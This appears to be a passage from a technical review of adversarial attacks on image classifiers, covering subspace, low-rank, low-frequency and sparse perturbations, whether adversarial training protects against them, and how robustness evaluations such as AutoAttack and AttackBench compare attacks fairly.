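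An ℓ2 attacker limited to a tenth of the pixels keeps √0.1, or 32%, of the full effect and needs 3.2 times the budget to match an unrestricted attack, so a budget of 0.5 becomes 1.58. An ℓ∞ attacker keeps only 10% and needs ten times the budget, so 8/255 becomes 80/255, almost a third of the full pixel range. The ℓ∞ attacker loses more because the allowance of an unavailable pixel can't be used on other pixels, as with dropped patterns under a spectral budget.

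The derivation fails for an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes. The best ℓ1 attack on a linear model puts the whole budget on the most sensitive pixel, so the result depends on whether the selection includes that pixel. Averaging over many pixels doesn't help, and Godfrey and colleagues found that the rule partly failed for ℓ1 budgets.

They tested the rule on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, drawing a new subspace for each picture. The success curves for different dimensions nearly coincided when plotted against the combined quantity. Success fell markedly only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the dimensions. This threshold is less general than the formula, because it depends on the budgets they tried and on how close the pictures lay to a decision boundary. The models were standard. Pictures that the models got wrong before the attack count as successes, so the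 ImageNet curve starts at about 27%.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) derived the same factor for ℓ2 perturbations in *Robustness of classifiers*. They proved that the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction within a random k-dimensional subspace is about √(d/k) times as large as the smallest one overall. A subspace with 1% of the dimensions requires a perturbation about ten times as large. For curved decision boundaries, the proof requires a limit on the curvature that becomes stricter as the subspace shrinks.

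Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 images for each of four pairings of network and dataset. When the search was limited to 1% of the dimensions, the measured ratio was on average 4% to 10% higher than predicted. The decision boundaries of these standard networks evidently curve little at such distances.

A random subspace is only a baseline, and a well-chosen one can do much better. Dohmatob and colleagues call a subspace adversarially viable if it retains at least a share α of the gradient's length for most pictures. Their theorem covers two-class classifiers whose gradient is not too weak and changes slowly from point to point. They prove that an attacker who searches a viable subspace with a small enough ℓ2 budget ε can fool at least the share of pictures whose margin is below αε/2, minus an allowance for pictures with weak or poorly aligned gradients. The margin is the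 model's score divided by the length of its gradient, and it estimates the distance to the boundary.

They also show how to find a viable subspace. The attacker collects gradients from many pictures, scales each to length 1, and takes the leading eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, as in PCA. If the eigenvalues of the chosen directions sum to s, the share of pictures for which the subspace retains less than α of the gradient is at most

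(1 − s)/(1 − α²).

With s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, this is 13%, so the subspace keeps at least half of the gradient's length for at least 87% of pictures. A small subspace can therefore work well if gradients from different pictures share directions. In experiments with two-class networks, including one that distinguished handwritten zeros from eights, the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others. A model with 1,000 classes may need many more directions.

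*Subspace Attack* (2019) also started from random subspaces. It describes score-based attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, each limited to 2,000 queries and confined to a random subspace that stayed fixed throughout the attack. This experiment led to a search for better-chosen directions.

### A subspace is not a rank limit

A rank limit leaves a similar number of free parameters but lets the attacker choose the directions for each picture. A random subspace with 183 dimensions, as many as a 32 by 32 matrix of rank 3 has free parameters, retains about √(183/1,024), or 42%, of a gradient's length, whatever the gradient looks like as a matrix. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best rank-three perturbation achieves a share that depends on the singular values:

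| Gradient of one 32 by 32 channel | Rank limit of 3 | Random subspace, 183 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Each singular value half the one before | 99% | 42% |
| Random entries | about 55% | 42% |
| All singular values equal | 31% | 42% |

The rank-limited attacker usually does better and always retains at least 31%, while a badly chosen subspace can retain nothing. But this requires the gradient's leading singular vectors, which a black-box attacker doesn't know.

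Testing random low-rank directions gives a gradient estimate that is no less noisy than testing unstructured ones. If u and v are random columns of length 1, the pattern uvᵀ captures on average 1/1,024 of the gradient's squared length, the same as an unstructured random direction. The sum of B such patterns can also have rank as high as B. A rank limit could help after the estimate is made. If the gradient is close to low-rank, truncating the estimate could remove noise along with the weak patterns, but the attacker needs enough queries for the strong patterns to stand out. Recht and colleagues showed that a low-rank matrix can be recovered from far fewer random measurements than it has entries, and small differences in a model's scores are roughly measurements of this kind.

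Some fixed subspaces limit matrix rank, though the PCA subspace does not. Enlarging a 56 by 56 pattern to 224 by 224 by interpolation amounts to multiplying it by a fixed matrix on each side, so the result has rank at most 56. The low-frequency patterns in QEBA also have rank at most 56. Both restrictions are much tighter than a rank limit of 56 alone, since they leave 3,136 free parameters per channel instead of 21,952.

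### Learning the directions from another model

Liu and colleagues use a subspace that they call low-rank to improve existing black-box attacks. The attacker needs a second model with known gradients and a collection of pictures, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the second model's gradient for each picture. In the main experiments, the model was DenseNet-121 and there were 9,000 pictures.
2. Use an attribution method, which estimates how much each part of a picture contributes to the model's answer, to mark the important parts of each gradient.
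3. Train an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct both the full gradients and the marked parts.
4. Draw random vectors in the compressed space and turn them into full-size patterns with the decoder, the autoencoder's second half.
5. Use these patterns in place of the random directions in an attack such as HSJA.

This procedure mainly gives the attacker information about which directions matter. It doesn't limit matrix rank, because the decoder can produce full-rank patterns. It also doesn't confine the perturbation to a subspace with the dimension of the compressed space. The attack adds up patterns from a nonlinear decoder, and together these can span many more dimensions.

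A PCA version built from the same 9,000 pictures performed about as well as ordinary HSJA. Liu and colleagues conclude that a linear method can't capture the structure of the gradients, but PCA clearly improved on HSJA in the QEBA experiments, so linearity may not be the problem. One gradient per picture gives at most 9,000 independent directions. Liu and colleagues kept 9,024 components, so their PCA discarded nothing and at least 24 components carried no information. By the formula above, a subspace that performs only as well as the full space holds about its proportional share of the gradient's squared length, here 6%. Li, Xu and colleagues kept a similar number of components but say they used 280,000 pictures, and the extra data could explain the different outcomes. However, they also say the pictures came from the ImageNet validation set, which has only 50,000.

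The choice of pictures mattered less. Against a bird classifier trained from scratch on CUB-200, ordinary HSJA reached a median ℓ2 distance of 1.81. The autoencoder version reached 0.58 to 0.62 with ImageNet pictures and about 0.76 with photographs of faces. Gradients from faces probably contain very little information about birds, so the decoder may have learned general properties, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to act together. Coarse patterns exploit the same property without a second model. Comparing them with the autoencoder would show how much the autoencoder adds, but Liu and colleagues report no test of coarse patterns.

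### How far the ordinary attack was from its optimum

Most tests used 100 pictures per setting, all classified correctly before the attack. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance that HSJA reached and the share of pictures for which it found no misclassification within a distance of 2. The restricted version uses GradCAM, one of four attribution methods that gave similar results.

| Dataset and model | Median distance, HSJA | Median distance, restricted | Accuracy, HSJA | Accuracy, restricted |
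|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 1.63 | 1.07 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 2.05 | 1.40 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 2.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Stanford Cars, ResNet-34 | 2.94 | 2.51 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The distance falls most on CUB-200, by more than two-thirds, and least on Stanford Cars. The saving in queries matters just as much to an attacker who pays for each one. On CUB-200, ordinary HSJA needed about 10,000 queries to bring accuracy down to 0.66, while the restricted version needed fewer than 1,000.

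These gains don't show that the learned directions contain unusually harmful perturbations, because any perturbation the restricted search finds is also available to the ordinary one. On CUB-200, the smallest successful perturbations therefore have a median norm of at most 0.82, and ordinary HSJA stopped at more than three times that. Restricted HSJA didn't reach the optimum either, since Sign-Opt, another decision-based attack, reached 0.55 on the same model with the learned directions. Large improvements are also easier to achieve when the baseline is weak. Bandits, a score-based attack, reached only 11.18 on CUB-200 without the learned directions and 2.73 with them, even though it receives more information from each query.

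A restriction can also make an attack much worse. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier method by Esmaeili and colleagues, which splits the image into a low-rank background and a sparse foreground and changes only the foreground. On the EfficientNet model, it reached a median distance of 16.33, compared with 2.05 for ordinary HSJA. Liu and colleagues say the method may do reasonably well with very few queries, but more queries did not bring its distance close to HSJA's.

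To measure how close a query attack comes to its optimum, a researcher should run a strong white-box attack, one that uses the model's gradients, on the same pictures and take the ratio of the two distances. Liu and colleagues report only one white-box distance, a median of 2.27 for C&W, and they don't name the model. That median is larger than three of the four restricted medians in the table, so it can't serve as a reference for a near-optimal attack.

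A second missing comparison is with an attacker who makes adversarial pictures against another model and either tries them on the target or uses them as starting points for HSJA. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from searching a smaller space and how much from simply having that model's gradients.

### The results on robust models

Liu and colleagues also attacked four models with defences, two under an ℓ2 budget of 2 and two under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

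| Defence | Norm | Accuracy, HSJA | Accuracy, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | ℓ2 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Defensive distillation | ℓ2 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Salman 2020 | ℓ∞ | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Chen | ℓ∞ | 0.76 | 0.59 |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean pictures against stability under attack. Liu and colleagues trained their own TRADES model on CUB-200 with a budget of 5. Under the restricted attack, its median distance fell from 2.95 to 0.88. The undefended CUB-200 model had almost the same results under that attack, with a median distance of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.20. A model that had learned to resist perturbations of norm 5 should have been much harder to fool than an undefended one. The training may have failed, or its budget may have used a different scale from the test. If white-box PGD also broke the model at a distance near 0.88, the low distance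 would reflect a weak model, and using the learned directions would have exposed no weakness that a standard test misses.

RobustBench provides a white-box reference for the Salman model, a ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. It lists the model at 52.9% accuracy on clean pictures and 25.3% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Liu and colleagues attacked only pictures that the model classified correctly, so the comparable figure is 25.3 divided by 52.9, or 0.48. The restricted attack's 0.47 is practically the same, since 100 pictures leave a sampling error of about five points. Ordinary HSJA's 0.58 overestimated the model's robustness by about ten points. The restricted attack's better search directions closed that gap but did not measurably outperform AutoAttack.

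## Does standard adversarial training protect against other structured perturbations?

If no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε changes a model's prediction on a picture, then no structured perturbation of that size does either, whatever its rank, frequency or position. The same guarantee covers any other constraint set inside the ℓ2 ball, such as a nuclear-norm ball of radius ε, because a matrix's Frobenius norm never exceeds its nuclear norm. For a colour picture, the guarantee holds if the three channels' nuclear norms add up to at most ε, or if each is at most ε/√3.

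The table shows how far a guarantee of radius 0.5 reaches on a 32 by 32 colour picture with values between 0 and 1.

| What the attacker's budget limits | Largest budget inside the ℓ2 ball |
|---|---|
| Sum of the singular values of all three channels | 0.5 |
| Sum of the singular values of each channel separately | 0.29 |
| Sum of the ℓ2 norms of the changes in separate blocks of pixels | 0.5 |
| Largest change, when 25 values may change | 0.1 |
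| Largest change, when all 3,072 values may change | 0.009 |
| Brightness moved, multiplied by the distance in pixels | 0.35 |

The last row describes the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one picture into another by moving brightness between pixels, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. Moving an amount m from one pixel to another changes two values by m, so the ℓ2 norm of the change is √2 · m. Brightness moves at least one pixel each time, so a Wasserstein budget of w limits the ℓ2 norm to √2 · w.

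An ℓ∞ guarantee of 8/255 covers all nuclear-norm attacks only up to a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, because no entry of a matrix exceeds its nuclear norm. Most tests of FWnucl use a much larger radius of 1 or 3, which allows perturbations outside the ℓ∞ ball, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, but if it has made a model robust to every perturbation in a norm ball, structured attacks inside that ball should fail too. It is less surprising when attacks outside the ball succeed, because the model wasn't trained to resist them.

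### Low-frequency patterns have low rank

Several attacks restrict a perturbation to slow waves across the picture. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, use the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. It writes a d by d channel as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. Up to a constant, the pattern with frequencies a and b has the entry

cos[π(i + ½)a/d] · cos[π(j + ½)b/d]

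at row i and column j. The first factor depends only on the row and the second only on the column, so every such pattern has rank one. An attacker who keeps the n lowest frequencies in each direction has n² patterns to combine. Every column of the result is a combination of the same n cosine curves, however, so its rank is at most n.

A Fourier wave can also run diagonally. Its entry is the cosine of a sum of two angles, one set by the row and one by the column, and

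cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

The wave is therefore a sum of two rank-one patterns, and its rank is at most two.

A successful low-frequency attack shows that a perturbation of rank n was enough, but a failed one doesn't rule out success with a perturbation of rank n built from other patterns.

Guo and colleagues ran the C&W attack on ImageNet images, restricting the perturbations to the lowest frequencies. The ℓ2 norms below are calculated from their mean squared errors.

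| Frequencies per direction, and highest possible rank | Share of all dimensions | Success rate | Typical ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |
| 28 | 1.6% | 100% | 3.2 |
| 14 | 0.4% | 95.5% | 4.9 |
| 7 | 0.1% | 56% | 4.8 |

Guo and colleagues call the result at 28 frequencies near-optimal. It takes almost 60% more ℓ2 norm than the unrestricted attack, but a random subspace of the same size would take about eight times as much. Low frequencies are evidently a good choice for an attacker restricting the search. These figures don't show whether adversarial training removes the advantage of low frequencies.

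### Low-frequency attacks on adversarially trained models

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with ten steps of PGD and the same ℓ∞ budget used in training, 8/255. They then repeated the attack with fewer and fewer cosine frequencies. The model misclassifies 12.9% of clean pictures, and the last column includes only the errors beyond those.

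| Frequencies per direction | Share of all dimensions | Pictures misclassified | Share of PGD's damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 54.6% | 100% |
| 24 | 56% | 48.1% | 84% |
| 16 | 25% | 46.4% | 80% |
| 8 | 6% | 37.0% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% | 33% |

Every restriction made the attack weaker, as one would expect inside the trained ball. The attack nevertheless kept a third of its effect with just 16 numbers per channel and a rank of at most four. (Removing frequencies can push some pixels past the ℓ∞ limit. Sharma and colleagues don't mention clipping them again, so some perturbations may lie slightly outside the ball.)

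On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, low-frequency PGD with momentum sometimes succeeded more often than the unrestricted version against an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet. Keeping only low frequencies raised the success rate of single-step attacks. It also helped ten-step attacks when the budget was 32/255 and the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label. When any wrong label would do, ten unrestricted steps succeeded so consistently that the restriction brought no gain. On a network without adversarial training, the low-frequency attack was weaker than the unrestricted one.

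Sharma and colleagues tested whether the gain came from searching fewer dimensions by keeping the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies instead. All three choices did worse than keeping low frequencies. The researchers conclude that adversarially trained ImageNet models are roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as ordinary models, and that their apparent robustness depends on attackers using high frequencies.

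The conclusion about low frequencies is plausible, but the model was hardly robust, since ten ordinary attack steps were enough to break it at 16/255. Both attacks had the same nominal pixel budget, so the low-frequency one mainly found successful perturbations faster. Adversarial training had made it harder for an unrestricted attack to increase the loss, but it had not removed the low-frequency perturbations.

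Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to CIFAR-10's small images, which limit how varied the frequency spectrum can be. The two models were also trained differently, so image size may not be the reason. On later adversarially trained ImageNet models, LoRa-PGD never beat PGD at an equal ℓ2 norm. LoRa-PGD doesn't favour low frequencies, but its results suggest that large images alone don't give a restricted attack an advantage.

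Low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones against defences that process the image before classifying it. The four best defences in a 2017 competition did this with a denoiser, random resizing, other image transformations or median smoothing. Sharma and colleagues put each of these steps in front of the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet and tested it with perturbations they had computed without the step. The denoiser, which came from the winning defence, added no protection against low-frequency perturbations.

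Kazemi and colleagues feared this kind of failure for defences that rely on perturbations having no pattern, though their own test on ME-Net didn't confirm it. But the attacker in this experiment ignored the processing step. An attacker who computed gradients through that step might have broken the same defences without restricting the perturbation's frequency.

### A single wave

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compares a standard wide ResNet with an adversarially trained one by adding one Fourier wave at a time, with an ℓ2 norm of 4, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The wave's sign was random, so this is a test of sensitivity rather than an attack tailored to each image.

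The standard network was very sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. The adversarially trained network was much more robust at high frequencies but less robust than the standard network at the lowest ones. A second test used random noise filtered to a narrow band and scaled to a norm of 8. When the noise contained only the three lowest frequencies in each direction, the standard network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. For high-frequency noise of the same norm, the adversarially trained network had the lower error rate.

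These perturbations far exceed the limits usually used in adversarial training. Even if the norm of 4 covers all three channels together, the wave changes some pixels by about 26/255, compared with a common limit of 8/255.

Adversarial training helped against fast waves and hurt against the slowest, but rank can't explain this reversal because a single wave has rank at most two at any frequency. The filtered low-frequency noise also has low rank, at most three. So a model's response to one family of low-rank perturbations doesn't reliably predict its response to another, even at the same norm.

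Yin and colleagues attribute the pattern to adversarial training discouraging the network from relying on fine detail, so that it depends more on slow variations in brightness and colour and performs worse when those change. When they attacked both networks with PGD, the perturbations against the adversarially trained one were concentrated in low frequencies, while those against the standard one were spread across the spectrum. Savostianova and colleagues see a parallel in their own finding that PGD's perturbations have a smaller nuclear norm on robust models. The two findings are consistent because a perturbation made of a few slow waves also has few large singular values.

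The evidence from natural image corruptions is mixed. Yin and colleagues report that adversarial training lowers average accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10 pictures from 90.0% to 72.6%, and on pictures with altered contrast from 82.3% to 77.0%. But it also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, from 96.3% to 87.3%. Fog lowers accuracy from its clean level by 6 points for the standard network and 15 points for the adversarially trained one. Altered contrast lowers it by 14 and 10 points, respectively. Fog is the only tested corruption that causes a larger drop for the adversarially trained network.

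*Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) describes the same trade-off between high and low frequencies for another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. It also reports that a model trained with an added regularisation method was fairly robust at both high and low frequencies. If that result holds up, adversarially trained models need not be weak at low frequencies.

A single wave can also serve as an attack. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to the Directions of Fourier Basis Functions*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) add the same wave to every picture. The attacker tries different frequencies and keeps the one that changes the most predictions, which requires only the predicted labels. For various architectures, one wave changed about 40% of predictions at an ℓ∞ size of 10/255 and about 70% at 20/255.

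Tsuzuku and Sato's explanation starts from a network made only of linear convolutions that wrap around at the picture's edges. Each layer treats every position in the picture alike, so it turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency. The direction that the network amplifies most is therefore a single wave. Real networks are not linear, but this helps explain why a perturbation of rank two can affect so many pictures. They found that middle frequencies worked best. The results of Yin and colleagues suggest that an attacker should try lower frequencies when the target has had adversarial training.

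### Sparse changes and moved brightness

A sparse attack changes only a few pixels, and changing k pixels in a channel produces a perturbation of rank at most k in that channel. Sparse attacks usually make large changes, which put them outside the ball used in training. Changing the values of ten pixels in a colour picture by their full range gives an ℓ2 norm of up to 5.5, eleven times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. If each value in those ten pixels changes by at most 8/255, the ℓ2 norm is at most 0.17, and the perturbation lies inside both the usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls.

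*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) adds such limits to make sparse changes harder to see. Its attack changes pixels only where the picture already varies a lot, and avoids edges that are exactly horizontal or vertical. Because the limits vary with the picture, the result may lie inside the ball a model was trained on for some pictures and outside it for others. Croce and Hein also adapted PGD to this constraint so that people could train models against the attack directly, instead of relying on protection from ordinary ℓ∞ or ℓ2 training.

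Group-sparse attacks change only a few blocks of pixels. Kazemi and colleagues cite a 2018 attack by Xu and colleagues that limits a group-lasso norm, the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the blocks. That sum is never smaller than the ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation, so a network that is robust within a given ℓ2 radius is also robust to group-lasso perturbations of the same radius. The same is true for the group version of FWnucl, which sums nuclear norms instead. Its strong results on ℓ2-trained networks used perturbations with a mean ℓ2 norm of about 2, well beyond a typical training budget of 0.5.

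With a Wasserstein budget, the attacker moves brightness between pixels instead of adding it. Moving a white pixel's brightness onto a black neighbour uses little of the budget, because the brightness travels only one pixel, but it changes two values by their full range, which ordinary ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls don't allow. An ℓ∞ ball does allow the attacker to brighten the whole picture slightly, which no rearrangement of existing brightness can do, so at the usual sizes neither the Wasserstein ball nor the ℓ∞ ball contains the other.

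Kazemi and colleagues cite Wong and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that classifiers should be invariant to small Wasserstein changes. They also treat that work as a warning that pixel-norm certificates may mean little under another measure. The table at the start of this section supports the warning, since an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers moving only about a third of one pixel's full brightness to a neighboring pixel.

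### Does leaving the trained ball explain the successes?

We can sort most of the results on adversarially trained models by whether the perturbations stayed within the budget the model should resist.

| Attack | Budget the model should resist | Size of the perturbation | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | about 8/255 | inside | weaker than PGD |
| LoRa-PGD at equal ℓ2 norm, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.5 | inside | weaker than PGD |
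| FWnucl at radius 1, MNIST | ℓ∞, 76.5/255 | mostly 1 to 5/255 | inside | accuracy of 95% and 98% |
| FWnucl at radius 3, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | mean ℓ2 norm of 3.0 to 3.4 | outside | accuracy of about 3% |
| LoRa-PGD at equal nuclear norm, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | probably well above 0.5 | outside | stronger than PGD |
| Lowest-frequency noise, CIFAR-10 | not stated | ℓ2 norm of 8 | outside the usual budgets | over twice a standard model's errors |

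Kazemi and colleagues don't report the largest pixel changes that FWnucl made on CIFAR-10, but the radius-3 attack clearly exceeded an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, since the mean ℓ2 norm of its perturbations is well above 1.74, the maximum possible within that budget.

At radius 1, the mean norm on a ResNet-18 was 1.38. A perturbation of that norm can fit inside the ball only if it is spread very evenly, with a root-mean-square change of 79% of the limit and no pixel beyond it. FWnucl's perturbations at this radius are nearly rank one, and the strongest pattern of a gradient is unlikely to have entries of almost equal size, so many of these perturbations probably left the ball too.

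The MNIST results include an apparent exception. Kazemi and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained networks, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Network | Clean | PGD | FWnucl, radius 1 | FWnucl, radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.38 | 95.79 | 95.26 | 92.76 |
| SmallCNN | 99.12 | 95.77 | 98.19 | 96.66 |

On LeNet, FWnucl did slightly more damage than PGD even at radius 1, although it changed most pixels by only a few intensity levels out of 255. PGD was allowed to change each pixel by much more, up to 76.5/255, but it took only 20 steps of 2.55/255. Unless it started from a random point, it could change a pixel by at most 51/255, two-thirds of the limit. The LeNet result may therefore be due more to poor tuning of PGD than to low rank. On SmallCNN, PGD was the stronger attack at both radii.

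Most of the successful perturbations work because they lie outside the norm ball used in training, but how much harm they do depends on their direction as well as their distance from the ball. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, noise of the same norm hurt the adversarially trained network more than the standard one at some frequencies and less at others.

Treating the loss as linear gives a rough estimate of how quickly protection fades as perturbations grow. Suppose training limits the loss increase to B for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε. A perturbation with a norm of 2ε can then increase the loss by at most 2B, whatever its structure. Real networks can exceed this limit for large perturbations, where the loss is no longer close to linear.

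### Training on more than one kind of perturbation

According to Sharma and colleagues, training only on ℓ∞ perturbations doesn't provide robustness to perturbations under other measures. A trainer could instead use a ball large enough to contain every attack of interest. To contain FWnucl's perturbations at radius 3 in each channel, an ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 3√3, or about 5.2, which is ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. That ball also contains changes of 24/255 to every value in the image, so the model would have to resist many perturbations that the trainer never wanted to include.

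The alternative is to attack each picture within several smaller sets and train on the strongest result, which takes more computation. With ten gradient steps per attack, ordinary adversarial training takes about 11 gradient computations per picture, ten for the attack and one for the model. With three constraint sets, it takes about 31. A linear model that is robust to several sets of perturbations is also robust to every weighted average of their members, because a linear loss at an average of points is never higher than the highest loss among those points. This may not hold for a deep network, so mixed perturbations need separate testing.

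Random corruptions provide some indirect evidence about training on a wider range of perturbations. For each of 13 corruptions of CIFAR-10 pictures, Yin and colleagues trained a network on all the other available corruptions and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy was higher than with standard training in 12 of the 13 cases, rising from 72.7% to 94.5% on Gaussian blur and from 54.3% to 90.2% on impulse noise. Accuracy on uncorrupted pictures fell by less than one percentage point. However, some of the corruptions are similar to each other, such as the different kinds of blur, and none are chosen to fool the model.

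Another of their experiments shows that training on similar perturbations can reduce robustness. They generated random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on real fog fell from 96% to 91% at the mildest setting and from 74% to 46% at the most severe. Real fog evidently has structure that its average spectrum doesn't capture. A network trained on one attack's low-rank perturbations could likewise remain vulnerable to other kinds of low-rank changes.

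Training on a structured set can also fail because the training attack is too weak. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) studied training with one-step attacks that may change only a limited number of pixels. This can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a model resists the one-step attack but not stronger ones. They attribute this to poorly chosen pixel locations in the one-step attack. They also found that the loss is more uneven for sparse perturbations than for ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 ones, which makes the problem worse. Softening the labels and using a loss that balances accuracy against robustness prevented the overfitting and narrowed the gap with multi-step training.

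### Training on low-rank perturbations

One-step low-rank training could run into a similar problem, because a low-rank attacker has to choose a few patterns much as a sparse attacker has to choose a few pixels. LoRa-PGD's random start would work poorly for such training, since its first step uses only a small part of the gradient. Computing the gradient's strongest patterns with an SVD would work better.

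Savostianova and colleagues propose using LoRa-PGD for adversarial training but leave the comparison with current training methods to future work. Liu and colleagues make a similar proposal, which they leave to later research. A defender needs to know whether the robustness gains Savostianova reports in her thesis extend to full-rank perturbations, since an attacker has no reason to stay within the rank limit.

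If the loss is linear, training against rank-limited perturbations must also give some protection against unrestricted ones. Training at rank r with an ℓ2 budget of ε limits how much an attacker can raise the loss using the r largest singular values of each channel's gradient. For an N by N channel, those values account for at least r/N of the gradient's squared norm. An unrestricted attacker with a budget of ε√(r/N) therefore can't raise the loss more than a rank-limited attacker with a budget of ε. For a 32 by 32 channel and a training budget of 0.5, the protected radius against all perturbations is at least 0.15 at rank 3 and 0.35 at rank 16.

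The model might learn to resist LoRa-PGD much better without becoming any more robust to PGD. Suppose its gradient starts with a norm of 1 and a single non-zero singular value, so a rank-three attacker gains ε. If training spreads the gradient evenly over 32 singular values and leaves its norm unchanged, the rank-three attacker's gain falls to 0.31ε, while an unrestricted attacker still gains ε.

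To check for this, a researcher could train otherwise identical models on low-rank perturbations, ordinary PGD perturbations, and a mixture of both, then attack each model with both kinds of perturbation at the same ℓ2 norm, as well as with AutoAttack. Measuring the singular values of each model's gradients before and after training would show whether training on low-rank perturbations had reduced the model's sensitivity or only spread it over more patterns.

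## How can attacks with different constraints be compared fairly?

When a model keeps 70% accuracy under an attack, some of the surviving pictures are safe from every perturbation in the constraint set. For the rest, a successful perturbation exists but the attack missed it. So

accuracy under attack = share of pictures safe from the whole set + share the search missed.

The safe share depends only on the model and the constraint set, while the missed share also depends on the algorithm. For example, an unstructured attack might leave 70% accuracy, with 60% of pictures safe and 10% missed, while a low-rank attack of the same norm might leave 68%, with 66% safe and 2% missed. The low-rank attack scores better, even though the unstructured set contains successful perturbations for more pictures. A fair comparison therefore requires an estimate of how good each search is and a defensible way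 to choose the two budgets.

### A stronger search

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame many overestimates of robustness on ordinary PGD's fixed step size and usual loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size automatically, and the user chooses only the number of steps. APGD starts with a step size of twice the norm budget and checks whether to halve it at set checkpoints, the first after 22% of the steps. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After each halving, it resumes from the best image so far.

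The usual loss, cross-entropy, fails when a model is extremely confident, because its gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A defender can cause this without changing any prediction, by multiplying all the class scores by a large constant. Croce and Hein therefore use

−(z_y − highest other score) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves this ratio unchanged, and the ratio is positive only when the model is wrong.

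AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy
- APGD with a version of the new loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients

Using varied attacks matters because single attacks sometimes fail badly. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.5% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy but 0% against APGD with the new loss. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

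Differences between searches can be as large as the effect of a rank limit. On Rice 2020, AutoAttack leaves 2.1 points less accuracy than the ten-step PGD that Savostianova and colleagues used, although both search the same ℓ2 ball. APGD with cross-entropy accounts for 1.2 of those points on its own. PGD's lead over LoRa-PGD at half the maximum rank is only 1.3 points. (Different numbers of pictures in the tests may explain part of the 2.1.)

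AutoAttack doesn't search rank-limited sets, but APGD could if it had a way to return to the constraint set after each step. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker can do this by truncating each channel to the allowed rank and rescaling the result. APGD also averages each new position with earlier ones, which can raise the rank, but it then returns to the set again. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, a 2022 paper, automatically selects and combines attacks, using AutoAttack's components as building blocks. A similar procedure could assemble an ensemble of low-rank attacks.

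### How close the search comes to the best known attack

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, measure search quality directly. They record the smallest successful perturbation that each attack finds for each picture, then plot the model's accuracy against the budget. A better attack has a smaller area under this curve. Their reference is the best known result, which takes the smallest perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found for each picture. Let ε₀ be the budget at which the reference brings accuracy to zero, and ρ the accuracy on clean pictures. An attack's optimality is

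(ρε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the reference),

with both areas measured from zero to ε₀.

In an example with three pictures that the model classifies correctly, attack A needs norms of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to fool it, and attack B needs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. The reference is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and ε₀ is 0.6. Each area equals the average norm, with anything above 0.6 counted as 0.6. That gives 0.40 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.37 for the reference, so A scores 86% and B scores 57%. Neither reaches 100%, because each missed a smaller perturbation that the other found.

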